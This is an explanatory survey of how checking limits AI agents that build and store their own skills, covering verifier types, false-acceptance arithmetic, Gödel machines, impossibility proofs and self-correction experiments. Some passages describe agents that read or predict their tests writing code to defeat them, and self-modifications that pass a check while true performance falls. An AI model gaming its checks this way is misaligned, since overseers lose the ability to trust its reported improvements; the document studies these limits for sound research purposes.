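# The generation-verification gap as a limit on agents that extend their own capabilities

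## How an agent adds to its own abilities, and what checking means

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to select the next action. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so whatever an agent works out about a file format or an awkward website is normally lost when the session ends. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that write scripts, instructions and notes for later runs to load. Self-extension means that an agent adds to its own skills, tools, notes or surrounding code in a way that lasts beyond one task.

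A common view is that an agent can reliably keep only the additions to its abilities that it can check. If so, agents should be able to extend themselves where checking takes little effort, as in much of programming, and should stall elsewhere.

An example will help. A machine shop gives an agent a folder of 3D scans and asks for the mass of each part. Each file describes a surface as a mesh of small triangles. The agent writes a script that joins every triangle to a fixed point, adds up the signed volumes of the resulting pyramids, and multiplies the total by the density of the material. The method is exact if the mesh is closed. If the scanner has left a hole, the script still returns a number, and the number is usually wrong. Suppose this first batch has no holes and the shop gets correct masses. The agent must now decide whether to store the script for next time. (A real scan-conversion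 failure turns up later, among the comparisons of self-written with human-written skills.)

### Skills, tools and libraries

A tool is a program the agent can call. A self-built tool is one the agent wrote, such as the scan script. A skill is any reusable procedure stored outside the model's weights, as instructions, code or both. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual package as a folder with a required file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. The agent's harness, the software that connects the model to files and programs, finds the folder and loads it. A skill library is all the skills an agent keeps from task to task.

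Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a skill as a tuple, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies (for example, the user has meshes and wants their masses). π is the procedure, T determines when it has finished or failed, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and the outputs. The error on a mesh with a hole is a fault in C as much as in π, because the script works for closed meshes but C allows it to be used on all meshes.

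Writers disagree on how to distinguish tools from skills. Jiang and colleagues treat a tool as a single fixed operation and a skill as something with several steps and its own stopping rule. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, puts less weight on form than on history, and counts a Python function as a skill if the agent proposes, revises and maintains it. Under the definitions above, the scan script is both a tool and a skill, and this overlap causes no problems.

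How a skill can be checked depends on whether it contains anything that can run. Code can be tested, but written advice can be checked only indirectly, such as by watching whether later tasks go better. Most skill packages consist of written advice. In a sample of about 767,000 community packages, Li and colleagues found that 59.9% contained only an instructions file.

### The loop

Self-extension starts when an agent attempts a task, leaving a record of actions and results. The agent generalises from that record to propose a skill, and many of the problems start at this step. For example, a script that worked on twelve closed steel parts becomes a procedure for "any scanned part". The proposed skill enters the library if it passes a check; otherwise, the agent discards or repairs it. Li calls this point the admission boundary and argues that it turns merely producing skills into learning,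 because an agent can generate plausible candidates with very little effort.

An agent can admit a change provisionally. PSN, one system in Li's survey, reverses a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. Other systems quarantine a new skill until it has proved useful.

Later, when a new task arrives, the agent retrieves skills whose descriptions resemble it. Adding even a correct skill makes this selection harder, because the agent has more skills to choose from. Li reports a controlled test in which selection accuracy was roughly 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills in the library, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Better indexing delays the decline. So checking each skill on its own, however well, does not show whether the library as a whole improves.

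Finally, the agent builds on what it has stored. It might write a shipping-cost skill that calls the mass script, then a quotation skill that calls the shipping-cost skill. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, is the standard example of the full cycle.

### Why a stored error costs more than a wrong answer

A wrong script in the library keeps producing wrong shipping labels until somebody notices, whereas a wrong mass for one part affects only one label. The agent has little reason to check the script, because scripts in the library appear settled.

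*MemDoctor* (2026) measured this for stored facts by planting errors in an agent's memory and tracking them. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when memory held no other evidence, but by only 10 when another record or image still supported the right answer. A library with one script per job is probably closer to the case with no other evidence.

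Errors can also spread in ways other than reuse. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes one in which a faulty record shapes the agent's next run and the agent stores that run too, so two records now contain the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe another, which they call error reproduction. An agent following a bad rule leaves records of bad actions, and when it later draws lessons from those records, it may write the same rule again in new words. Deleting the original rule does not remove the records or the reworded versions.

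Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that discarded it, testing both on tasks that had played no part in building the memory. The agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four settings. The largest difference was with the model Llama-4-Scout on simulated household chores, where they succeeded 54.7% of the time, against 26.7% for the agents that stored it. The smallest difference was 3.3 points. This shows that storing guidance can hurt performance, but not whether the harm came from false guidance or from sound guidance applied in the wrong place.

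A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the skills' content. On 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is a single task, which is weak evidence that incorrect skills do harm. The agent completed six fewer tasks with incorrect skills than with correct ones, and most of that difference is the benefit that correct skills would have added. Because the skills were frozen, the experiment could not measure whether errors lead to further errors. The evidence that they do is weaker. In most of six logged settings, rules derived from suspect rules were more often suspect themselves, but the audit lacks group counts and cannot establish cause.

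Building skills on other skills adds to the risk, because errors carry over. If the mass script is wrong for open meshes, the shipping costs and quotations based on it are also wrong, though each may pass its own test. Jiang and colleagues use the term "skill debt", by analogy with the technical debt of hastily written software.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should keep the raw records of its attempts and their outcomes, and write fresh guidance from them each time. Their design averaged 59.9% success across nine settings, against 49.0% for a library of stored guidance. The agent doesn't have to judge a skill before keeping it, but it still needs to know which past attempts succeeded, and in these tests the benchmarks provided that information.

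### Kinds of check

A verifier, or check, is whatever determines whether an output or a new skill is good enough to keep. The table lists kinds of verifier from strongest to weakest and shows whether each would catch the fault in the scan script.

| Kind of check | In the scan example | Does it catch the hole? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker: software that verifies every step of a formal proof | A proof that the sum equals the volume of any closed mesh | It forces the condition "closed" into the open, but does not inspect the shop's files |
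| Execution check: runs the work and observes the result | A test on a 2 cm cube, which should give 8 cm³ | Only if a test file has a hole |
| Simulator: runs the work in an artificial setting | Artificial scans of shapes with known volumes | Yes, if the simulated scanner leaves gaps as the real one does |
| Comparison with a reference: sets the result beside a known answer | Masses of five parts from the shop's scales | Yes, if one of the five scans has a hole |
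| Model judge: a language model or trained scorer rates the work | Another model reads the script | Perhaps |
| The agent's own opinion, or self-verification | The agent rereads its script | Unlikely, having missed the problem once |

A simulator is strictly a form of execution check, but it has its own row because its results are only as reliable as its resemblance to the real world. A person can also be the verifier, by weighing a part or by reading and judging the code, but Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that human judgement is expensive, noisy and hard to scale.

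The order is rough. It ranks checks by how far a pass can be trusted on what the check covers, and strong checks tend to cover little. Five weighings on a scale could expose a wrong density, which a proof about triangles could not. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, ranks checks similarly, with execution above trained judges and the model's own confidence at the bottom. It notes that checks nearer the top are more reliable but cover a narrower range of tasks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) sorts fields of work instead of checks, from those with executable tests and exact answers, through those that use simulation, reproduction of a reported result and experiments with instruments, to those where experts score work that has no agreed right answer.

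Here, a task is "cheap to check" if its result can be judged quickly, automatically and fairly reliably. Li rates execution checks as costly per candidate skill and model judges as moderate, which seems to contradict the idea that programming is easy to check. Much depends on whether a test suite already exists. Writing and running one takes work, but an agent that inherits one gets a fairly reliable verdict without needing a person to judge the result.

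Any check can err by keeping something wrong (false acceptance) or discarding something right (false rejection). If the agent rejects a good scan script, it has to write the script again. False rejection can also strip the library of skills for rare tasks, which have few chances to prove useful. Accepting a bad script causes the spreading harm described above. Model judges tend toward false acceptance, the more dangerous error, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues list high false positive rates among these judges' main weaknesses.

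The damage depends on what the check has to sort. Let p be the share of candidate skills that are good, a the share of bad candidates the check accepts, and r the share of good ones it rejects. The share of good skills in the library is then

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

If a check rejects 10% of good candidates and accepts 10% of bad ones, and half the candidates are good, then 90% of the library will be good. If only a tenth of the candidates are good, as might happen on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, the same check yields a library that is only half good. A check that accepts good and bad candidates at the same rate yields a library with the same share of good items as the original candidates.

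### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that checking limits self-extension may mean quite different things.

- **Unchecked additions do not reliably help.** This is the modest version. An agent that stores whatever it writes may sometimes gain, but nobody should count on it. Steady gains across many kinds of task with no check of any sort would refute it.
- **The quality of the check bounds the gain.** Better checks permit more improvement, and extra attempts cannot make up for a poor one. It would be in trouble if weak and strong checks led to equally good libraries.
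- **Self-extension stops where cheap checks end.** On this view agents will go on extending themselves in programming and make no lasting headway in fields such as law or history, where experts score the work by judgement. Sustained progress in such a field would count against it, as would agents that build trustworthy new checks for themselves.

Evidence for the modest version does not establish the strongest version, although people often present it as if it did. A noisy check may still allow slow gains, which are consistent with the bound but not with the stopping claim. The stopping claim also assumes that the supply of easy checks is roughly fixed.

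### Two opposed meanings of "gap"

The phrase "generation-verification gap" runs through this literature with two meanings that pull in opposite directions.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use it for something useful. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a model f. Let a verifier g score those outputs, and reweight them so that high-scoring ones count for more, or simply drop those below a threshold. The gap is the quality after this filtering minus the quality before:

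gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

A large gap means that the outputs the verifier keeps are much better than the model's average output, so the model has room to improve by learning from them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the term in the same sense for the case where a verifier picks one answer out of several.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues treat the gap as a defect. They measure it by taking the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is right (Pass@K) and subtracting the share for which the verifier picks a right one. A large gap here means the model produces good answers but the verifier fails to find them.

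Suppose a single answer is right 40% of the time, a batch of answers contains a right one 80% of the time, and the verifier picks a right one 55% of the time. The gap is 15 points in the first sense (55 minus 40) and 25 in the second (80 minus 55). When the verifier picks one answer per question, the two gaps always add up to the difference between the batch and single-answer rates, here 40 points. A better verifier therefore widens the first gap and narrows the second by the same amount, and a perfect verifier would make them 40 and zero.

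From here on, "generation-verification gap" means the gain from filtering, as Song and colleagues define it, which can be zero or negative. "Selection shortfall" means how far the verifier's picks fall short of what the samples contain. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that much work on self-improvement assumes models are better at checking than at producing. It adds that this assumption is fragile when verifiers are imperfect, and that the reverse is true in some documented cases.

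## What formal results say about checking as a limit

### The gap in full

The gain from filtering depends on several quantities that Song and colleagues define separately. The generator f gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, f(y | x). The utility u(x, y) is the response's true quality, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A running system cannot consult u, so a verifier g supplies an estimate, û(x, y), and a weight function w turns the estimate into a weight. With a simple threshold, the weight is either 1 or 0. The reweighted outputs follow

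f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y)),

where f_w is the generator after filtering. The estimates determine which responses survive, but the gap compares average true utility before and after, so a verifier that confidently prefers bad answers produces a negative gap.

The gap is positive if, on every prompt, the weights the verifier gives to the model's responses are positively correlated with their true utility. A verifier can meet this condition while making many mistakes. The responses must also differ in quality, because filtering changes nothing if the model returns the same answer every time.

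A generator that is right 99% of the time has almost no room left. Its gap cannot exceed one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle ones that only a very good verifier would catch. Song and colleagues therefore add a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room for improvement:

gap_rel = average over prompts of (quality after filtering − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before).

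On a single prompt, going from 99% to 99.5% and going from 40% to 70% both give a relative gap of 0.5, although the first is a gain of half a percentage point and the second a gain of 30.

Self-training ends by training the model to imitate the filtered outputs, and the model improves by at least the gap minus the quality lost in imitation. An agent with a skill library skips this training. It loses quality when later runs don't find the right skill or use it in the wrong place, and the formula doesn't include this loss.

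### What a check does to a skill library

Suppose an agent proposes 100 skills, of which 30 are right, and its check accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 27 right skills and 14 wrong ones enter the library, so about 66% of the library is right. The gap is the 36-point increase from 30%, about half of the 70 points a perfect check would add.

Many tasks need several skills at once. If a task needs three skills and fails unless all of them are right, an agent's chance of finding all three is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 29%. The table shows how this chance changes with the check.

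| Check | Share of library that is right | Chance that three skills are all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3% |
| Accepts 90% of right skills, 20% of wrong ones | 66% | 29% |
| Accepts all right skills, 20% of wrong ones | 68% | 32% |
| Accepts 90% of right skills, 2% of wrong ones | 95% | 86% |

Eliminating false rejections barely improves the chance of success, but cutting false acceptance from 20% to 2% triples it. Proposing more skills, say 1,000 instead of 100, gives the agent a larger library with the same proportion of bad ones. Better proposals do help, because if 80% of them were right, the check that accepts 20% of wrong skills would also produce a library that is about 95% right.

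The last column assumes that each skill is right or wrong independently of the others. Skills by the same agent may well share a misunderstanding, which would make their errors cluster. Depending on how the errors are distributed, the true chance that three skills are all right could be anywhere from zero to 66% in a library that is 66% right. In a library that is 95% right, it is at least about 85%.

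Someone also has to know the check's error rates. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that to show a false acceptance rate of 5% or less, the check must be tested on wrong work from about 59 separate tasks and reject all of it. Showing a rate of 2% or less takes about 149 tasks. Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate evidence. In one case, a model judge passed four bad runs of a single task. Counting tasks put the upper limit on its false acceptance rate near 37%, whereas counting runs would have suggested 20%. An agent in a small machine shop is unlikely to have 59 known failures for one kind of skill, so it will often rely on a check whose error rates are unknown.

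### Whether checking is easier than producing

People often expect a useful gap because they believe that checking work is easier than doing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike says that confirming a possible bug somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it. *The Future of Facts* suggests that checking is easier for factual questions because judging a statement is a choice between true and false, while producing an answer means getting a sequence of words right, with a chance of error at each step.

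The formal version of the argument comes from complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts believe P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them.

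One problem that may be easier to check than to solve is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that small language models trained to tell correct routes from incorrect ones learned to do so without learning to produce correct routes.

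John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So if P and NP differ, checking is easier than producing a solution among problems where checking is easy, which is a much smaller claim. Wentworth gives an example where checking is harder: anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wide disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, as Wentworth takes Christiano to believe, then people can safely delegate most work.

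Defenders of the slogan that verification is easier than generation reply that a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. This works well unless the producer is searching for programs that fool the check, because those will also look simple. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence against such flaws, since nobody can list a flaw that nobody can spot. The defenders answer that in some fields the truth can be observed directly. For example, a person who doubts a reported security hole can watch someone break in through it.

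How hard checking is compared with producing also depends on the number of right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has a single right answer, anyone who can produce it can check other answers by comparing them with it. Someone who can only check answers may need an exponential number of guesses to produce the right one. When many answers are right, the producer needs only one of them, while the checker may have to judge borderline cases. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) similarly observes that a speaker can choose what to say, but a listener has to deal with whatever they hear.

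A skill can usually be written correctly in many ways, as countless scripts could compute the mass of a scanned part. A skill is also meant to work on a whole class of inputs. One scan with a hole can refute the claim that the script works on every scan, but no number of successful runs can prove it. However, the agent writes the skill and can make it easier to check. It could have the mass script count how many triangles share each edge and stop unless the answer is always two, as it is for an ordinary closed surface. The script then only has to give the right mass for scans that pass this check, so a tester can confirm more of what it is meant to do. How hard a skill is to check therefore depends partly on how the agent writes it, and complexity theory gives no reason to assume a positive gap on a new kind of task.

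### Changing only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the ways its environment may respond, and the utility it should maximise. The searcher generates proposed rewrites, each paired with a proof. When a proof establishes that switching to the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

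An agent that leaves its code alone can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof must therefore show that running the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is based on this requirement and guarantees the higher utility if the axioms are consistent. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. Consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly, in which case a valid proof could lead to a harmful change.

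Checking takes almost no effort in this design, because the searcher can build proofs only with instructions that never add an invalid step. Finding a proof is the hard part, though some proofs are easy to find. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine, where the benefit clearly exceeds the small effort of rewriting, whatever the exact utilities are. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time must pass over some real improvements.

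Schmidhuber argues that this restriction should not worry us, since humans cannot do much either when no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt changes without proof because tests went well. An agent that reads scans has no axioms describing the customer's scanner, so the Gödel machine is best treated as an ideal that never accepts a bad change but rejects an unknown, perhaps very large, number of good ones. Later systems drop the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmark tests.

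### A limit on every automatic check

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that any fully automatic check must either miss some improvements, as proof-based checks do, or accept some changes that are not improvements. The paper treats an agent as a program that scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q scores higher. A check V takes p and q, always finishes, and accepts or rejects the change.

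Let p be a program that scores 0, and suppose that V never makes a mistake. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and V has accepted a program that is no better than p. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has missed an improvement. Either way V has made a mistake, so no such check exists. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way.

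Only the combination of guarantees is impossible. A check that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and one that accepts everything never misses a good one. Moser and colleagues also close several apparent escapes:

- A check that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time fails as well, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of coin flips and take the likelier verdict.
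- Asking only for some improvement from a list of proposals, instead of a verdict on each, does not help either.
- Hiding the check's code stops an agent from writing the troublesome q, but a q that defeats the check still exists.

A check that consults a person falls outside the theorem, because it is no longer a program that is certain to finish.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible programs. A script that computes masses does not run its own acceptance test and reverse the result, so the theorem gives little information about how often a decent check would err on such scripts. It is more relevant to agents that can read or predict their tests, since they can tailor their code to the test's result.

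Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the evaluation. A program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The agent may offer only a fixed number of candidates and must produce each one within a time limit. The check can run every candidate and return the first that beats the current program. The self-referring candidate now fails because it would have to run the whole check inside itself. The check runs each candidate for up to T steps, so the self-referring candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

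These guarantees cover the timed score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but always just misses the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another, which raises the timed score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The check measured the timed score correctly each time, but the program now solves half as many tasks. This example doesn't involve self-reference, so it is more relevant to working agents than the impossibility theorem is. Any agent that faces timeouts or a short test suite could decline in the same way. Occasionally re-testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

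### Checks that make occasional mistakes

Most real checks are noisy. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a classifier that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a system's parameters when safe and unsafe changes overlap on the features available to it. A stricter threshold lets through fewer unsafe changes but also fewer safe ones. If δ is the false acceptance rate, the share of safe changes accepted is at most C · δ^β, where C is a constant and β is below 1. To keep the sum of the false acceptance rates finite over an endless run, δ has to shrink. If it shrinks like 1/n^p after n steps, with p above 1, the expected number of good changes accepted is also finite, so the system almost surely stops improving. A check that proves each change safe avoids this limit because its false acceptance rate is always zero.

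Scrivens also calculates that over a million steps, with false acceptance rates that add up to no more than one, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a sound proof-based check accepts about 500,000. The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the classifier separates safe from unsafe changes. It assumes two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and at three standard deviations the same formula gives about 40,000. The theory also assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same over time, and the endless-run result does not hold for some error rates that shrink very slowly. For skill libraries, this means that demanding almost no errors from a weak check rejects nearly everything, though few users need a million updates with at most one mistake.

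A less strict standard allows a known share of mistakes. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence of improvement, and describe the trade-off between wrong changes, missed improvements and the resources spent on checking. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) go further and control the share of accepted changes that are bad. Their method compares the old and new versions of an agent on one validation task at a time and adds up the evidence. It accepts the change when the evidence crosses a threshold, which depends on how much of a preset error budget remains. They prove that the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by more than a set tolerance stays within the budget. The proof assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation tasks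 can inflate a new version's score.

Gao and colleagues then tested the method on agents that revised their own harnesses, using two language models and three benchmarks of question answering and programming. Under the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the validation score, an average of 45.59% of accepted changes were inferior. The new method cut this to 2.78%. Although more cautious, it also produced the largest average gain of the methods compared, 24.84 percentage points. Of the formal results, this one is the most closely tied to working agents. But it requires a trustworthy score on each validation task. The statistics guard against luck and would not help if the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

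### Finding solutions faster and accepting more kinds of task

An agent may start to pass more checks because it has become better at finding solutions, or because the check can now accept solutions to tasks for which it could accept none before. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) defines two sets of tasks to separate these cases. An agent's native reach is the set of tasks for which the check can accept some solution under the default permissions and aids. Its closure frontier is the set for which the check can accept some solution under any permissions and aids that the current rules allow. Neither set depends on how quickly the agent finds the solution.

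Lu illustrated the difference with a program-repair task. Each program takes four or eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in a tree of operations. Every operation starts as AND, and the agent can use AND, OR or XOR to make the program's outputs match a hidden table. After each wrong attempt, the check returns an input on which the program fails. One search method tries candidates in a fixed order without using these inputs. The other stores the failures and skips every candidate they rule out.

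Lu ran both methods on the same targets in the same order, for 36,864 paired runs in all. In the largest setting the agent could reach 2,187 different targets. The search that ignored failures needed 1,094 calls to the check on average, and the search that remembered them needed about 10. Given enough time, both reached every target, so a hundredfold saving in calls added no new tasks. (The saving leaves out the work of ruling candidates out, so the total computation did not fall by the same factor.)

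Changing the rules did increase the number of tasks the agent could reach. With eight inputs, it could reach 81 targets if it could edit only the lowest operations in the tree, and 2,187 if it could edit all of them. Lu proved that no search method could reach one of the new targets under the old rules. That target's output is true when all of the first half of the inputs are true, or all of the second half, and a tree whose top operation must remain AND cannot produce it.

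Lu shows that if repeated runs of a noisy check are independent, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate but, like faster search, does not change the set of acceptable tasks. Repeated calls to the same model judge are usually not independent.

The experiment used no language model and its check was exact, so the numbers do not carry over to ordinary agents. The distinction still applies to them because it follows from the definitions. A rising score under a fixed check cannot show that an agent has moved beyond what the check can accept. This makes the claim more precise that self-extension stops where checks that take little effort end, but it does not prove the claim, since the boundary moved as soon as the rules changed. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents can soundly make such changes themselves.

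### Models that train on their own judgements

Two theories describe how far a language model can improve by training on answers that it has judged itself. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that self-training makes existing knowledge easier to reach, a process they call sharpening. This would explain how a model can learn from its own outputs even though processing data cannot create new information. The model already gives good answers some probability, and training shifts more probability to the answers it scores highly. Scoring an answer can be much easier than finding one that scores highly. For example, a model can readily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case.

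Huang and colleagues prove that sharpening by sampling and scoring requires coverage: the model must already produce the highest-scoring response reasonably often. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by that response's probability, so a probability of one in a thousand gives a factor of a thousand. Under further assumptions, a method that explores unusual responses can reduce the number of samples needed.

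The theory scores each answer by the likelihood the model assigns to it, so the "best" answer is the most likely one, whether or not it is right. Huang and colleagues tested this score on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most likely one. This often gave higher accuracy than the standard method of choosing the most likely next word at each step. Likelihood therefore carries some information about correctness, at least on those tasks.

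The argument about information applies only to a closed loop, where the model receives nothing from outside. When an agent runs its script on a file, or somebody weighs the part, the result comes from outside the model. Sharpening therefore does not limit agents with execution checks, though it may describe agents that only reread their own work.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the course of self-training over time. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about an answer it samples, and U_v its uncertainty about the answer it picks after scoring several. Lower values are better. The solver-verifier gap is U_s − U_v, and Sun and colleagues assume that a quantity E, which grows with this gap, drives both kinds of improvement:

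dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, with α greater than β.

If E is roughly linear in the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially and both uncertainties level off. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the gap eventually closes. A model that starts with U_s at 1.0 and U_v at 0.8 ends with both at 0.6. If U_v starts at 0.9 instead, both end at 0.8. The initial gap therefore determines how much the model can improve.

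Exponential curves closely fitted the results of ten rounds of training, explaining over 90% of the variation for the small model Phi-4-mini. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 30% to 45%, measured on the questions used in training. Sun and colleagues call their model of training phenomenological, meaning it describes the curve without deriving it from how the network works. Their assumptions imply that the curve levels off, so the close fit supports the curve's shape more than the proposed cause. Uncertainty fell as accuracy rose in these tests, but the two are different measures.

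They also tried replacing some of the model's own picks with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Whether these answers were added early or late in training made little difference. On MATH, they raised Phi-4-mini's final accuracy by about 1 point and that of another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by 3 points. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, Llama-3.2-3B ended slightly worse than it did without them. Its initial training set there was 1.6 points less accurate with the outside answers than with only its own picks.

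## Experiments on whether models can judge their own answers

The theories of self-training assume that a model's judgements of its own answers carry some information about which ones are right. Researchers have tested this mostly on questions with known answers. They ask the model to judge its own answers without showing it the correct ones, then measure how often its judgements are right.

### Early tests of self-correction

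*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could improve an answer just by reviewing it, as many researchers then hoped. Models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again. On the word problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on multiple-choice questions about common sense, from 75.8% to 41.8% after two reviews. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems could lead it to abandon a right answer.

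Earlier papers had reported gains on the same benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. A model can do well on a multiple-choice test this way even if it can't judge its own answers, because it can keep guessing until it is told to stop.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that an ordinary program can check, such as combining four numbers to make 24 or colouring a network so that no two linked points match. In almost every type of puzzle, GPT-4 got worse results when it reviewed its own work, because it rejected too many correct solutions. Results improved substantially when a reliable program checked the answers instead.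 Most of that improvement remained when the researchers removed all feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer, so GPT-4 had gained mainly from being stopped at a correct answer and little from the feedback.

Both papers tested models that are now old, using prompts alone. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and many of these models check their work as they go. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such a phrase doesn't prove that the model really checked its work. Still, the early results come from models that answered first and reviewed only when asked, so they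 provide little evidence about whether newer models can correct themselves while reasoning. Later experiments mostly measure how much a separate round of judging adds.

### How much filtering helps

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model judge each answer once, and compared accuracy before and after dropping the answers it rated lower. In the most stable judging method, the model wrote out its reasoning and then scored the answer from 1 to 10.

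With this method, filtering on GSM8K added 2.8 points to the 48.8% accuracy of the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points to the 81.7% accuracy of the 72-billion version. Those gains are roughly 5% and 11% of the distance to perfect accuracy. Song and colleagues found that this share, the relative gap, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. Some of the smallest models gained nothing or lost accuracy by filtering.

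These gains are modest, and models scored their own work generously. The Qwen-1.5 models most often gave their answers 10 out of 10. The trend also became unreliable when Song and colleagues tested instruction-trained models. It held for one of three families, and they tested only three models from that family.

The type of task mattered as much as model size. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but filtering added less than a percentage point for every model tested. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking its own answer adds little.

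Sudoku should be the opposite case, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. On 288 small puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 percentage points. But the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, and in other families only the largest models gained much. Sudoku can therefore be too hard for a model to check, even though a program can do it in a few lines. As an after-the-fact explanation, Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of graded mathematics in training but little graded Sudoku.

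### Judging facts and recalling them

*The Future of Facts* seems to contradict the result on factual questions, because it found that models often judge facts better than they recall them. Eight open models were trained on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, each worded ten ways. The models learned to recognise a true statement before they could produce the answer. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed quickly while recognition declined more slowly.

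A test of commercial models found the same pattern. GPT 5.4 recalled the right final score for 50% of basketball games played around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. The gap between judging and recalling was wider in smaller versions of the models, and more reasoning effort didn't close it.

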